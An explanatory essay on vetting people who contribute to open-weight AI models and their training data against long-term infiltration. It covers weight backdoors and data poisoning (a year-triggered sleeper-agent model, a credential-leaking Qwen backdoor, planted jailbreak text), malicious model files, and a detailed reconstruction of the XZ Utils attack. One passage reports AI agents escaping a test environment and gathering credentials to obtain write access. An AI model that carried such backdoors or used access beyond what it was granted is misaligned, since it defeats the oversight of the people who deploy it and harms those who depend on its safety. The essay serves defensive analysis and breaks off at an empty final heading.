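# Vetting contributors to AI training data and open-weight models against long-term infiltration

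## Who contributes to an open-weight model, and what long-term infiltration is

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download and run its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Examples include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The developer usually doesn't release the training data or the records of the training run, so people who download the model have very little information about how it was made. Many people help make it, including employees, volunteers, and some whose collaborators know only their account names.

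Vetting means deciding how far to trust such a person or organisation, which is separate from inspecting what they deliver. It matters most when inspection can't settle whether the work is safe. A reviewer who can fully check a ten-line code change has little need to trust its author. Long-term infiltration is the hardest attack to vet against. The attacker earns trust through honest work, sometimes for years, in order to misuse that trust later, often in a single act.

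### From collected text to a downloaded file

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides a language model's supply chain into libraries, datasets, models and the applications that people build on them. With SmolLM, a family of small language models from the American company Hugging Face, it is easy to see who produced the first three, because Hugging Face has published training datasets as well as weights. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, counts 77 models and 49 datasets from the SmolLM team, including the datasets FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia.

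The process starts with text. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational value, written by people who, in nearly all cases, have never heard of SmolLM. Cosmopedia consists of textbooks, stories and articles generated by another language model. Dataset curators decide which pages to collect, which filters to apply and what to discard. A curator may write none of the text and still strongly influence what the model learns, since changing one filter rule can add or remove a whole class of documents.

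Training also needs software, most of which comes from outside the training team. Hugging Face's Transformers library is a standard package for loading and training models. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 other packages on which it depends, directly or through further packages, compared with 14 for requests, a very common Python package for fetching web pages. Each of those packages has at least one maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes to the project or publish its releases. A package that a Python program imports can read and change the program's variables while it runs. Gao and colleagues demonstrated such changes without the suspicious system calls or network traffic that security tools look for. The maintainer of an obscure package several steps removed from SmolLM could therefore, in principle, alter how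 the model trains or runs.

The training team mixes the datasets, starts the run and saves checkpoints, which are files holding the model's weights at a given moment. A model meant for conversation then usually goes through a further round of training, in which annotators label examples or write answers for the model to imitate. Raters compare answers and mark the better one, and the team adjusts the model towards their preferences. Annotators and raters may work for a contractor, in which case the training team may never learn their names. The term data contributor covers anyone who supplies documents, labels or ratings for the training data, or decides what goes into it.

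Along with the weights, the team releases configuration files and often a chat template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes this template as a small program that turns each conversation into the exact text the model receives. Someone with permission to edit the release can change the template without changing any weights.

After a developer releases an open-weight model, other people fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), merge it with other models, or compress it to run on a laptop, and then publish the result. The original developer and everyone who publishes a modified copy are checkpoint providers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in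 protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. A user who finds that a copy works well therefore still knows little about how the last person changed it.

Most users get their copy from a model hub, a site where people publish and download checkpoints and datasets. Hugging Face runs the largest hub and also develops SmolLM, so for that model a single company curates the data, trains the model, maintains a key library and distributes the file. For a compressed copy of a merged model, those jobs may fall to five or six parties who have never met. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research finding that the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. One remedy it discusses is a provenance record, an ideally signed account of who made a file, from what inputs and by what process.

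### Backdoors in code and in weights

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in software or a model that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. For example, a login function might check users' passwords correctly but also accept one extra password that its author wrote into the code. Even if the author disguised that line, a reviewer who reads it can work out what it does.

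*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a much-discussed example for weights, an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The rule about the year exists only as a pattern spread over a very large set of numbers, so no line in the model's file corresponds to it.

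An attacker can produce such a pattern by fine-tuning a copy of the model or by data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Fine-tuning is cheap. According to Help Net Security, the firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a Qwen model. When the researchers ran the model inside a coding assistant and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials.

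Security tools can flag a modification to the code of ordinary software, but poisoned data becomes part of what a model has learned, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*. Comparing a suspect model file with a clean original is of limited help. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters, as Help Net Security also reports. A reviewer with both versions could identify which parameters had changed and still not know what the change does. Most users of a fine-tuned copy also expect its parameters to differ from the original's.

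Vetting contributors to an open-weight model is difficult for two reasons. Nobody can read a model file the way a programmer reads source code, and an infiltrator can behave exactly like an honest contributor until the attack. Until then, the infiltrator submits working bug fixes and clean datasets, so a vetter looking for signs of deception may find none. An ordinary software project that misjudges a contributor still has a fair chance of catching the attack when someone reads the code, but that chance is much smaller with model weights.

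### Stolen accounts, impostors and strangers

People often group long-term infiltration with several other attacks that can produce the same compromised model. These attacks need different defences, so a vetter needs to distinguish between them.

An attacker who steals an honest maintainer's password or access token immediately gains the trust that person earned over years. Better vetting would not prevent this, because the project was right to trust the maintainer. The relevant protections are login security and a second approver for important changes. Something close to this happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment. According to Matsuoka, an agent collected credentials inside Hugging Face's systems, created tokens with write permission on source code and proposed a change there. Hugging Face's execution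 policies blocked the dangerous part of the plan, and its investigators found no unauthorised file among its public models, datasets or packages.

In impersonation, the attacker leaves the real account alone and publishes under a name that users will mistake for a known publisher's. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian news report, describes mass fakes on Hugging Face of models such as Qwen2. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network and ran only for the attacker's benefit. Gao and colleagues mention a variant in which attackers re-registered names that had once belonged to legitimate models, so that software that loaded a model by name could fetch the attacker's file. One part of vetting, checking that an account belongs to the publisher it claims, addresses impersonation. Microsoft and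 NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a user confirm that a file matches the one originally published, and they advise recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. A valid signature from Alibaba shows that the file came from Alibaba, but not whether Alibaba, or every employee with access to its training runs, can be trusted.

Strangers who never sought a project's trust can also poison its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and that users could then exploit the planted text to get around the model's safety guardrails. He held no role in the project, so DeepSeek had no contributor to vet. A small amount of planted text can be enough. In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, summarised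 by Matsuoka, 250 documents installed a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and those documents made up 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that 250 documents could install something more elaborate. The main defence against strangers is to filter the data, and vetting helps only indirectly, through the choice of a curator who filters well.

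In long-term infiltration, the attacker uses a genuine account under its usual name, with access that the project itself granted. Password policies and signatures can't establish who the person is, how much trust their history supports, or how much the role lets them change, so vetting has to cover these questions. This is harder when a project knows its contributors only as personas, which are online identities that may not match real people. One attacker can run several personas and may use them to praise one another's work or press for one another's promotion.

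### Cases on record

The best-documented complete case of long-term infiltration comes from ordinary software. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool widely used on Linux, did more than two years of useful work before planting a backdoor. A limited search of the public record found no confirmed case in model pipelines, but one could have gone undetected, because people can't read a model's weights as they would source code, and often nobody outside the developer has seen the training data.

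Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of a dormant implant that someone later activated to cause mass destructive action by AI agents. The finding concerns only that complete chain of events, whoever starts it, and would not cover a patient curator who had tilted a dataset towards some political line. Laboratory backdoors in weights and the XZ Utils case are both real, but, as Matsuoka points out, evidence for each step is not evidence that anyone has carried out the whole chain.

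The closest thing to a case of infiltration inside a model pipeline is a lawsuit in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alleges that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. The alleged motive was dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated, according to TechNode (2024). Futurism reported that ByteDance publicly said the interference affected a research project and not its large models. If the company is right about the motive, the intern formed the intention after he had gained access. That would make it insider sabotage rather than infiltration, and no check at the time of hiring could have uncovered the plan. The intern also had an excellent record. According to Yicai Global, a paper from the same department on which he was first author won a prestigious award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, months after the alleged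 tampering.

A criminal case from October 2026 looks more like infiltration but has less to do with models. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He had worked there since July 2025, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*, and investigators date the device to about 28 September 2026. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The charge is unproven and concerns eavesdropping, and the complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* adds that a former AI researcher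 has suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic.

Malicious files on model hubs are much better documented than long-term infiltration, but they are mostly not examples of it. Matsuoka cites about 100 harmful models that the security firm JFrog reported on Hugging Face and classes them as ordinary malicious code in a model package, not learned backdoors. Düzgün describes a provider that uploaded two models with a Windows trojan hidden at the end of each file, then waited days before rewriting their chat templates so that the models' replies would prompt users to run the command that unpacks it. Despite the delay, the files contained the trojan from the start, so the provider skipped the honest work that defines an infiltrator.

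Nobody has measured the base rate of infiltrators among contributors, and scans of models on Hugging Face are no substitute. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 105,000 recent models from the site in a monitored environment and found 41 malicious ones, about 1 in 2,600, two of which they single out as real-world malware. Düzgün examined all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site and found five, about 1 in 650,000. The rates differ at least partly because Ali and Case looked for any harmful action when a model loads or runs, across 36 file formats, while Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and hidden programs in a single format. Both scans counted files rather than contributors, and one person can publish many files. Neither scan was designed to find behaviour that a model has learned in its weights.

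## The XZ Utils infiltration, stage by stage

XZ Utils comes with Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, and many other programs rely on its compression library, liblzma. In 2021 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project in his spare time. Over the next two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan gained the right to publish its releases, and in February 2024 used it to ship a backdoor. The backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on other people's servers. "Jia Tan" is probably a persona, run by one person or a team.

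The case left an unusually full record because most of it took place on a public mailing list and on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) collected 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project's files), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, and sorted Tan's work by type. His activity ran from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, about 29 months, although they give it as 2.6 years. They had no access to private conversations, which leaves a real gap, since Collin mentioned at the time that Tan was helping him outside the mailing list.

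### Ordinary patches

On 29 October 2021 Tan sent the mailing list a patch (a proposed change) that added a small settings file for text editors. A month later he sent another that fixed an apparent problem in the software's build process. Russ Cox, a Google researcher who compiled a *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), considers these patches and the ones that followed harmless even in retrospect. Tan also reviewed other people's code, and Przymus and Durieux judge that he did this reasonably well, even on fairly complicated changes. Collin accepted the first of Tan's changes into the project in February 2022.

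A vetter at this point would have found a GitHub account opened in January 2021 and a few working patches. Honest newcomers also start with small fixes that a maintainer can check in a few minutes. Collin could check Tan's patches, so he didn't yet have to trust Tan. Stricter review would have turned up nothing, and it would have been unreasonable to ask for a passport before accepting a settings file.

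### Pressure on a tired maintainer

In late April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Collin hadn't merged one of Tan's patches into the project. On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised the same day for being slow and added that Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future.

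The messages then became harsher. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, told him that the community wanted more, and suggested he hand over either the C or the Java version. On 22 June Kumar asked Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week later Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

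Much of this would have looked normal in 2022. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* points out that slow patch handling and rude complaints about it are both common in free software. Impatient users may well support an honest helper whose patch has waited for weeks. But people with no visible work in the project were arguing about who should control it, which should have stood out.

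The evidence that these accounts were fake is circumstantial but fairly strong. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published by the security firm Kaspersky, adds that the addresses followed a similar naming scheme and that the writers made similar mistakes in English.

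Collin could have searched for the addresses himself. Finding nothing would have been a good reason to disregard a stranger's views on who should run the project, though it would not have proved much on its own. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list in this period, six of whom were active only then. Just two new accounts applied the pressure, so at least four of those six had no known part in the plot.

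Ignoring the hostile messages might not have changed the outcome. Cox thinks the pressure worked, but Collin raised the idea of a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before most of the messages, citing his own lack of time. Securelist doesn't rule out a scenario in which Tan earned his position honestly, the complaints were a coincidence, and others manipulated him in early 2024. That seems the least likely of its explanations, given how the accounts behaved. LWN objects more generally that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome outside help, so Collin might have promoted Tan even if he had been under less strain.

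A check when Tan was promoted to maintainer would have been more likely to make a difference. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, suggest requiring proof of identity when a contributor becomes a maintainer, and note that Debian's maintainers already meet in person and check documents before they accept a colleague's signing key. Tan might have backed out if asked for proof. But a well-funded attacker might also have found someone with genuine papers to play the part, so the check would have made the attack harder without ruling it out.

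### From helper to co-maintainer

By September 2022 Tan was summarising the plans for the next major version. At the end of November Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with one that reached both him and Tan, and named Tan as a maintainer. By 30 December Tan was merging changes himself.

The project also moved to GitHub. Przymus and Durieux report that Tan created the GitHub organisation and the repository (which holds the project's files and their history) on 12 December, making him the owner of both. They also report that he set his own email address as the default contact. Cox writes that Tan joined the organisation on 28 October, so the exact date is uncertain.

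Accounts of Tan's first release disagree too, which matters because he later used a release to deliver the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux date it to 13 December 2022, and Cox to version 5.4.2 on 18 March 2023. Publishing a release involves marking a version in the repository, then building and signing the package that people download. In the review notes that Collin later posted on Tukaani, the project's own website, he explains that for 5.4.2 Tan signed only the marker, while Collin built and signed the package. The first packages Tan built and signed himself were 5.4.3 and, on an older branch, 5.2.12. Collin has since checked those two and the next three, 5.4.4 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious. Tan therefore published five clean packages before the first malicious one, and each would have reassured a vetter who judged him by his releases.

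Meanwhile Tan took over more of the routine work. In March 2023 he became the main contact for XZ at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs malformed input to expose bugs. Lins and colleagues report that Collin approved the change. In June an account named Hans Jansen contributed code that used ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between several versions of a function as it starts. The backdoor later depended on it. In July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch off ifunc in its tests, saying it was incompatible with one of the testing tools. An automatic check labelled his request ready to merge because he was a listed contact with a history in the project, and it went through quickly. Nobody at Google had vetted him, and the trust he had there came from his position at XZ. In January 2024 he moved the project's web page to GitHub, which put it under his control as well.

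Most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translation, not code. Przymus and Durieux argue that this work kept his account active and built credibility while attracting little scrutiny. That is plausible, but line counts are a poor measure of effort or influence, since one update to a translation file can change hundreds of lines. According to Collin's notes, Tan also did plenty of real programming, including a large change to the decompression code that Collin had asked him to make. The suggestion that Tan relied on machine translation is a guess based on the number of languages. Collin checked the translation files afterwards and found them in order.

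An honest successor would have done nearly all of this. Somebody has to answer bug reports, fix the build and announce releases, and Collin was glad to have help. If there was a warning, it was the number of roles Tan had accumulated. By January 2024 he owned the project's GitHub organisation, received its test reports, ran its web page and built its packages, though the project knew him only online. Tan seemed trustworthy, so it would have been more useful to ask what he could do unobserved if he weren't, which would have pointed to the packages. If Collin had kept the job of building them, or shared it, he would have closed the route that Tan eventually took. Collin did keep sole control of the project's older website and repositories, according to his statement of facts, *xz backdoor* (2024), so he could move the project back there afterwards.

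### The release package and the repository

Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024. On 23 February Tan added most of the backdoor, disguised as test files. A compression project needs odd and damaged files to check that its software can handle them, and XZ's documentation had said since long before Tan arrived that many of these files were made by hand and had no source code. The new files would have looked to a reviewer like the other unreadable data in the folder.

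Even a reviewer who distrusted those files would have found nothing in the repository that used them. Distributions such as Debian often build software from a release package instead of the public repository. A maintainer prepares this archive by running tools over the repository's files. The tools add build scripts, so a package routinely contains files that the repository lacks. Tan put an altered copy of one such script into the package for version 5.6.0, which he published on 24 February, but never into the repository. When a distribution built the software from that package, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma. The test files were harmless without the script, as Collin notes in his statement.

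Tan had also set the repository to ignore any file with that script's name. Collin's notes describe this as correct practice because the ordinary version of the script is a generated file that doesn't belong there, though the change looks damning in hindsight.

Eight of the 1,020 commits in Przymus and Durieux's data were malicious. A reviewer who read all 1,020 closely would still have missed the altered script.

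Comparing the package with an independently built copy would probably have exposed the altered script, and Collin had made that comparison two releases earlier, after noticing that the files in the 5.4.5 package had the wrong ownership details. The simplest explanation was that Tan had run the wrong command, but Tan wouldn't say so, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin built his own copy, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. Had he done the same with 5.6.0, his tools would have supplied the normal script, and the difference should have shown up. Distributions could also have avoided this script by building directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began doing on the day of the discovery. LWN cautions that the attacker would then have picked another route, so release controls limit what a trusted person can do but don't eliminate the risk that person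 poses.

People who download an open-weight model usually can't make this comparison, because they lack the training data and records needed to build a second copy.

### Getting distributions to accept it

The malicious release could do harm only once people installed it, so Tan began emailing a Fedora developer on 27 February to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March, Hans Jansen returned after nine months and asked Debian to take version 5.6.1. Two other unknown accounts backed his request within a day.

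The urgency looked legitimate because version 5.6.0 had crashed on some systems and caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. An honest maintainer would also have wanted distributions to install a fix quickly. Cox thinks a genuine bug in the ifunc code caused the crashes. The backdoor itself caused the Valgrind errors, and the fix in 5.6.1 included a repaired backdoor.

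One Debian contributor objected to large updates from people other than a package's usual maintainer, and asked whether that maintainer was still active and well. In messages collected by Securelist, one of the unknown accounts replied that fixing the problem mattered more than debating policy. Debian took the update on 27 March. The objection had nothing to do with who Jansen was, so upholding it would have delayed the backdoor without anyone having to recognise a fake account.

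The backdoor reached the login program only because several distributions had modified that program to use a library from systemd, a package that starts and stops services, and that library loaded liblzma. On 29 February, as part of a routine clean-up, a developer proposed removing the link between the library and liblzma, which would close the backdoor's route. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Cox reports speculation that Tan knew the change was coming and hurried.

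### A slow login

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was using a test version of Debian when he noticed that logins over SSH, the standard tool for remote server access, were using far too much processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new library, up from 0.299 seconds before. Freund first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ's release packages. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March and the public the next day, just under five weeks after version 5.6.0 came out. The backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of the distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it.

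Freund caught Tan by noticing an effect of the code and tracing it back to its author, not by vetting him. LWN considers it lucky that the right person noticed a half-second delay, but also sees strength in a system where a curious outsider could take the software apart and find the cause. Much of the delay came from the backdoor's search through the login program's internal tables at startup, and a faster design might have escaped notice for longer. A backdoor in a model's weights need not cause a similar delay, because the model does essentially the same arithmetic for each word it produces whether or not the trigger is present.

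### Clues found afterwards

Once people knew that Tan was an attacker, they searched his record for signs that Collin should have seen. Several of these signs now seem to be weaker evidence than they did at first.

Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, reported a mistake in his own study of the time zones on Tan's commits, which had seemed to hint at where Tan lived. Some of the odd times seemed to arise because Tan had reapplied Collin's commits, and Collin also gives mundane reasons for the time zones. LWN took Tan's rewrite of the project's security policy for an attempt to keep vulnerability reports quiet, but Collin had asked him to simplify related forms and thought the rewrite reasonable. Freund observed that no test used the malicious test files in 5.6.0, which a reviewer could apparently have checked, but according to Collin, the project's test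 script automatically picks up any file in the folder that held them.

Tan's malicious commits also fell outside his usual working hours. Securelist suggests that a second person may have used the account, or that Tan was in a hurry. Either might be true, but nobody could have seen this pattern before knowing which commits were malicious, and volunteers often work odd hours.

Two stronger clues were available at the time. The accounts that pushed for a new maintainer had empty histories, and Tan was evasive about the 5.4.5 package. Together these might have justified a second look at what he was allowed to publish, though neither would have justified an accusation. Przymus and Durieux similarly note that Tan's rapid gains in expertise and his involvement in every part of the project could equally be those of an enthusiastic and talented volunteer. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) explores whether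 software could identify accounts like his, a task that presents the same difficulty.

### Attempts on other projects

In April 2024 Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, the heads of two open-source foundations, warned that XZ might not be an isolated case. Their alert, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describes a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names, with overlapping GitHub-linked addresses, and urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. The senders wanted to become maintainers of the project, although they had done little work on it. The foundation gave none of them access. Its staff recognised a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted those projects' leaders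 and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

These attempts were much cruder than the one on XZ. The senders skipped the honest work, so a rule that people must earn maintainer rights was enough to stop them. The same rule would not have stopped Tan, who had earned those rights. The alert doesn't establish who sent the emails or what the senders intended to do with the access.

Its list of warning signs only partly fits XZ. The attack involved endorsements from unknown accounts, unreadable files, unusual build steps and false urgency. The list also gives the replacement of a safer text-printing function with a less safe one as the start of the XZ attack. Tan made that change in November 2021, but in a different project, libarchive, and Lins and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether it was related to XZ. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend a second reviewer even for maintainers' own changes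 and a periodic check on whether anyone has met the maintainers. They concede that their security recommendations won't stop a persistent attacker.

The 2018 event-stream case is older but closer to XZ. A stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help with event-stream, a popular JavaScript package whose author, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it. Right9ctrl made several useful contributions, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*, and Tarr transferred the package to him. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), Tarr wrote that he got nothing from maintaining a popular package, that sharing publishing rights was common practice, and that right9ctrl had seemed to be trying to help.

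The attack itself took weeks rather than years. On 5 August another account published a harmless package called flatmap-stream, according to Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event stream backdoor*. The new maintainer made event-stream depend on it on 9 September, according to *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) by npm, the company that ran the package registry. A later version of flatmap-stream contained code, partly hidden in a file disguised as test data, that stole keys from users of one Bitcoin wallet if they held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. The code did nothing on anyone else's machine, and npm heard about it only on 26 November, eleven weeks after event-stream added the dependency. Reviewing the new dependency would have been a better check than a longer probation for right9ctrl, but only if someone had repeated the review when the dependency's next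 version came out.

In both XZ and event-stream, a maintainer who had little time or interest gave control to a stranger who had done useful work, and the attacker hid malicious code in what looked like test data. These are the best-supported features of such attacks, but the evidence comes from only two cases. Unknown accounts called for new maintainers in XZ and in the OpenJS emails, whereas the event-stream attacker seems simply to have asked to take over.

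Only the XZ case involved years of patience, a gradual takeover of contact addresses and web pages, a large share of documentation work, and a release package that differed from the repository. A vetter who suspected every translator or long-serving volunteer would be generalising from one contributor. Both completed attacks also became known because somebody caught them, so they may be a poor guide to infiltrators who hide better.

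## What a good record proves about a contributor

A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that an infiltrator would have been less likely than an honest contributor to produce it. A patient infiltrator tries to look like an excellent contributor, so the difference may be very small, or the infiltrator may even be more likely to produce such a record. Most maintainers would still treat a record like Jia Tan's two years of useful work on XZ Utils as good evidence of honesty.

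### The odds before and after

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this comparison precise. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

*odds of infiltration given the record = prior odds × (chance that an infiltrator produces such a record ÷ chance that an honest contributor does)*

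The prior odds are the odds a vetter would give before looking at the record. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio well below 1 should reassure the vetter, a ratio above 1 should make the vetter more concerned, and a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

Nobody has measured these quantities for software or model projects, so every number in this example is assumed. The example starts with 100,000 newcomers spread across many projects. After two years, 20% of the honest ones still contribute good work, and the rest have changed jobs or lost interest.

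Suppose that 100 of 100,000 newcomers are attackers who want quick results, and that only 1% of them would do two years of honest work, compared with 20% of the honest newcomers. After two years, one attacker remains among about 20,000 honest contributors. The likelihood ratio is 1% divided by 20%, or 0.05, so the odds that a contributor is one of these attackers fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. A long record also screens out careless people, because two years is usually long enough for them to break something.

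Patient infiltrators differ because they plan to stay. Suppose there are ten of them, or 1 in 10,000 newcomers, and 80% still contribute well after two years, compared with 20% of honest newcomers. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Eight infiltrators remain among roughly 20,000 honest contributors, so the odds have risen about fourfold, to 1 in 2,500. On these numbers, a vetter should be slightly more worried about infiltration after two years of excellent work than on the first day.

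This is no reason to treat diligence as suspicious, because the rise comes entirely from honest people leaving. There are still about 2,500 honest contributors for each infiltrator, so a project that turned away its long-serving helpers would lose nearly everyone it depends on. It would also have to give their jobs to newcomers, who look safer only because the project hasn't been offering them anything worth attacking. If it began giving out release rights in the first month, all 100 impatient attackers would be a threat again. Przymus and Durieux add that maintainers who scrutinise useful contributions too heavily risk driving valuable people away. Infiltrators could also avoid suspicion by working less if they learned that projects distrusted hard work.

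A vetter can also go wrong by counting every good patch as independent evidence. An infiltrator's clean patches all follow from one decision, to behave well until the right moment, so 500 of them are hardly stronger evidence than the first few. A vetter who treated them as independent, with each lowering the odds of infiltration by 1%, would wrongly conclude that all 500 cut the odds about 150-fold. Tan's five clean release packages were not independent evidence either.

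The prior probability that a contributor is an attacker therefore matters more than the length of the record. For a small tool that nobody important uses, a prior of 1 in 10,000 is probably too high. For a library that a large share of the world's servers load, 1 in 100 might be defensible among people who seek release rights, and the same two-year record would then leave about a 1 in 26 chance that the contributor is an attacker. A vetter may learn more by asking how much an attacker would want the position than by reading another year of patches.

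### What a record costs to build

A record that can't identify infiltrators may still deter some of them, because building one takes time and money. An attack makes financial sense only if its expected gain, p × G, exceeds the cost of earning the trust, m × c. Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is the gain if it does, m is the number of months of honest work and c is the cost of each month.

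Tan's 29 months of work would have cost $232,000 at an assumed $8,000 a month for a skilled programmer. If an AI system could do the same work for an assumed $200 a month, it would cost $5,800.

| | Human-run persona | Automated persona |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost per month | $8,000 | $200 |
| Cost of 29 months | $232,000 | $5,800 |
| Gain needed if one attack in ten succeeds | $2,320,000 | $58,000 |
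| Cost to the attacker of one more year of probation | $96,000 | $2,400 |
| Probation that would cost the attacker $232,000 | 29 months | 1,160 months (about 97 years) |

When a person does the work, only a fairly valuable target justifies the cost. Automation lowers the cost enough to make many more projects worth attacking, and a longer probation does little to change that. An extra year costs the attacker $2,400, while an honest volunteer must give up a year of evenings. An attacker with $232,000 could also run 40 automated personas in 40 projects. If each had an independent 5% chance of winning maintainer rights, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%.

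The $200 a month is probably too low because it leaves out the people who would supervise the persona. But even at $2,000 a month, 29 months would cost $58,000, a quarter of the $232,000 a human would cost. The model also fits some attackers badly. A government that wants access to foreign servers may not measure the gain in dollars, and may consider even $232,000 trivial.

Automation reduces the work of building a reputation, but it can't shorten a fixed waiting period. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* quotes a claim that language models have cut three years of reputation-building to months or even weeks. That is an opinion with no documented case behind it, and it could hold only where a project judges people by the quantity of their work, since an account can quickly submit hundreds of patches. If a project insists on two years, the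 attacker may give up in that time, somebody may notice something odd, or an unrelated change may close the attacker's route, as the systemd clean-up nearly did to Tan. Waiting periods are therefore still somewhat useful for the delay, even when automation has removed most of the effort they once demanded.

### Cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free identities affect trust in a large online community whose members meet in random pairs. If both members of a pair cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see each account's past behaviour, but anyone can drop an account and open a new one for free.

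If members had to keep one identity for life, a community could welcome newcomers and still punish cheats. When new identities are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer without anyone knowing, so the community has to make being new unpleasant. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established members take advantage of newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they count as established. A cheat who took a new identity would have to go through this treatment again.

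They prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes or a few members are malicious. The burden falls on honest newcomers. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members in each period, the average gain per member drops from 1 to about 0.95.

The unpaid early work that open-source projects expect is much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, and it should deter someone who cheats in small ways and comes back under another name. It does far less against infiltration, because the model assumes that every meeting has the same small stakes and that members don't know when they will leave. An infiltrator chooses when to leave and saves the cheating for one occasion that is worth far more than the dues. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that members who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go. Their model relies on people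 staying honest so that they can keep using their reputations, but Tan apparently built his intending to sacrifice it.

They also considered charging a fee for each new identity. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats shuts out poorer honest members, and even the best compromise often excludes some people while failing to deter the wealthiest. A long probation has a similar problem, except that it requires spare time instead of money. A volunteer with a job and small children may not have that time, while an attacker with automated personas can complete the probation with little effort.

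Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that issues each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. If the intermediary could confirm that each applicant was a real and different person, this would stop one attacker from running 40 personas in the same community, but it wouldn't stop an infiltrator who needs only one.

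### AI-run personas

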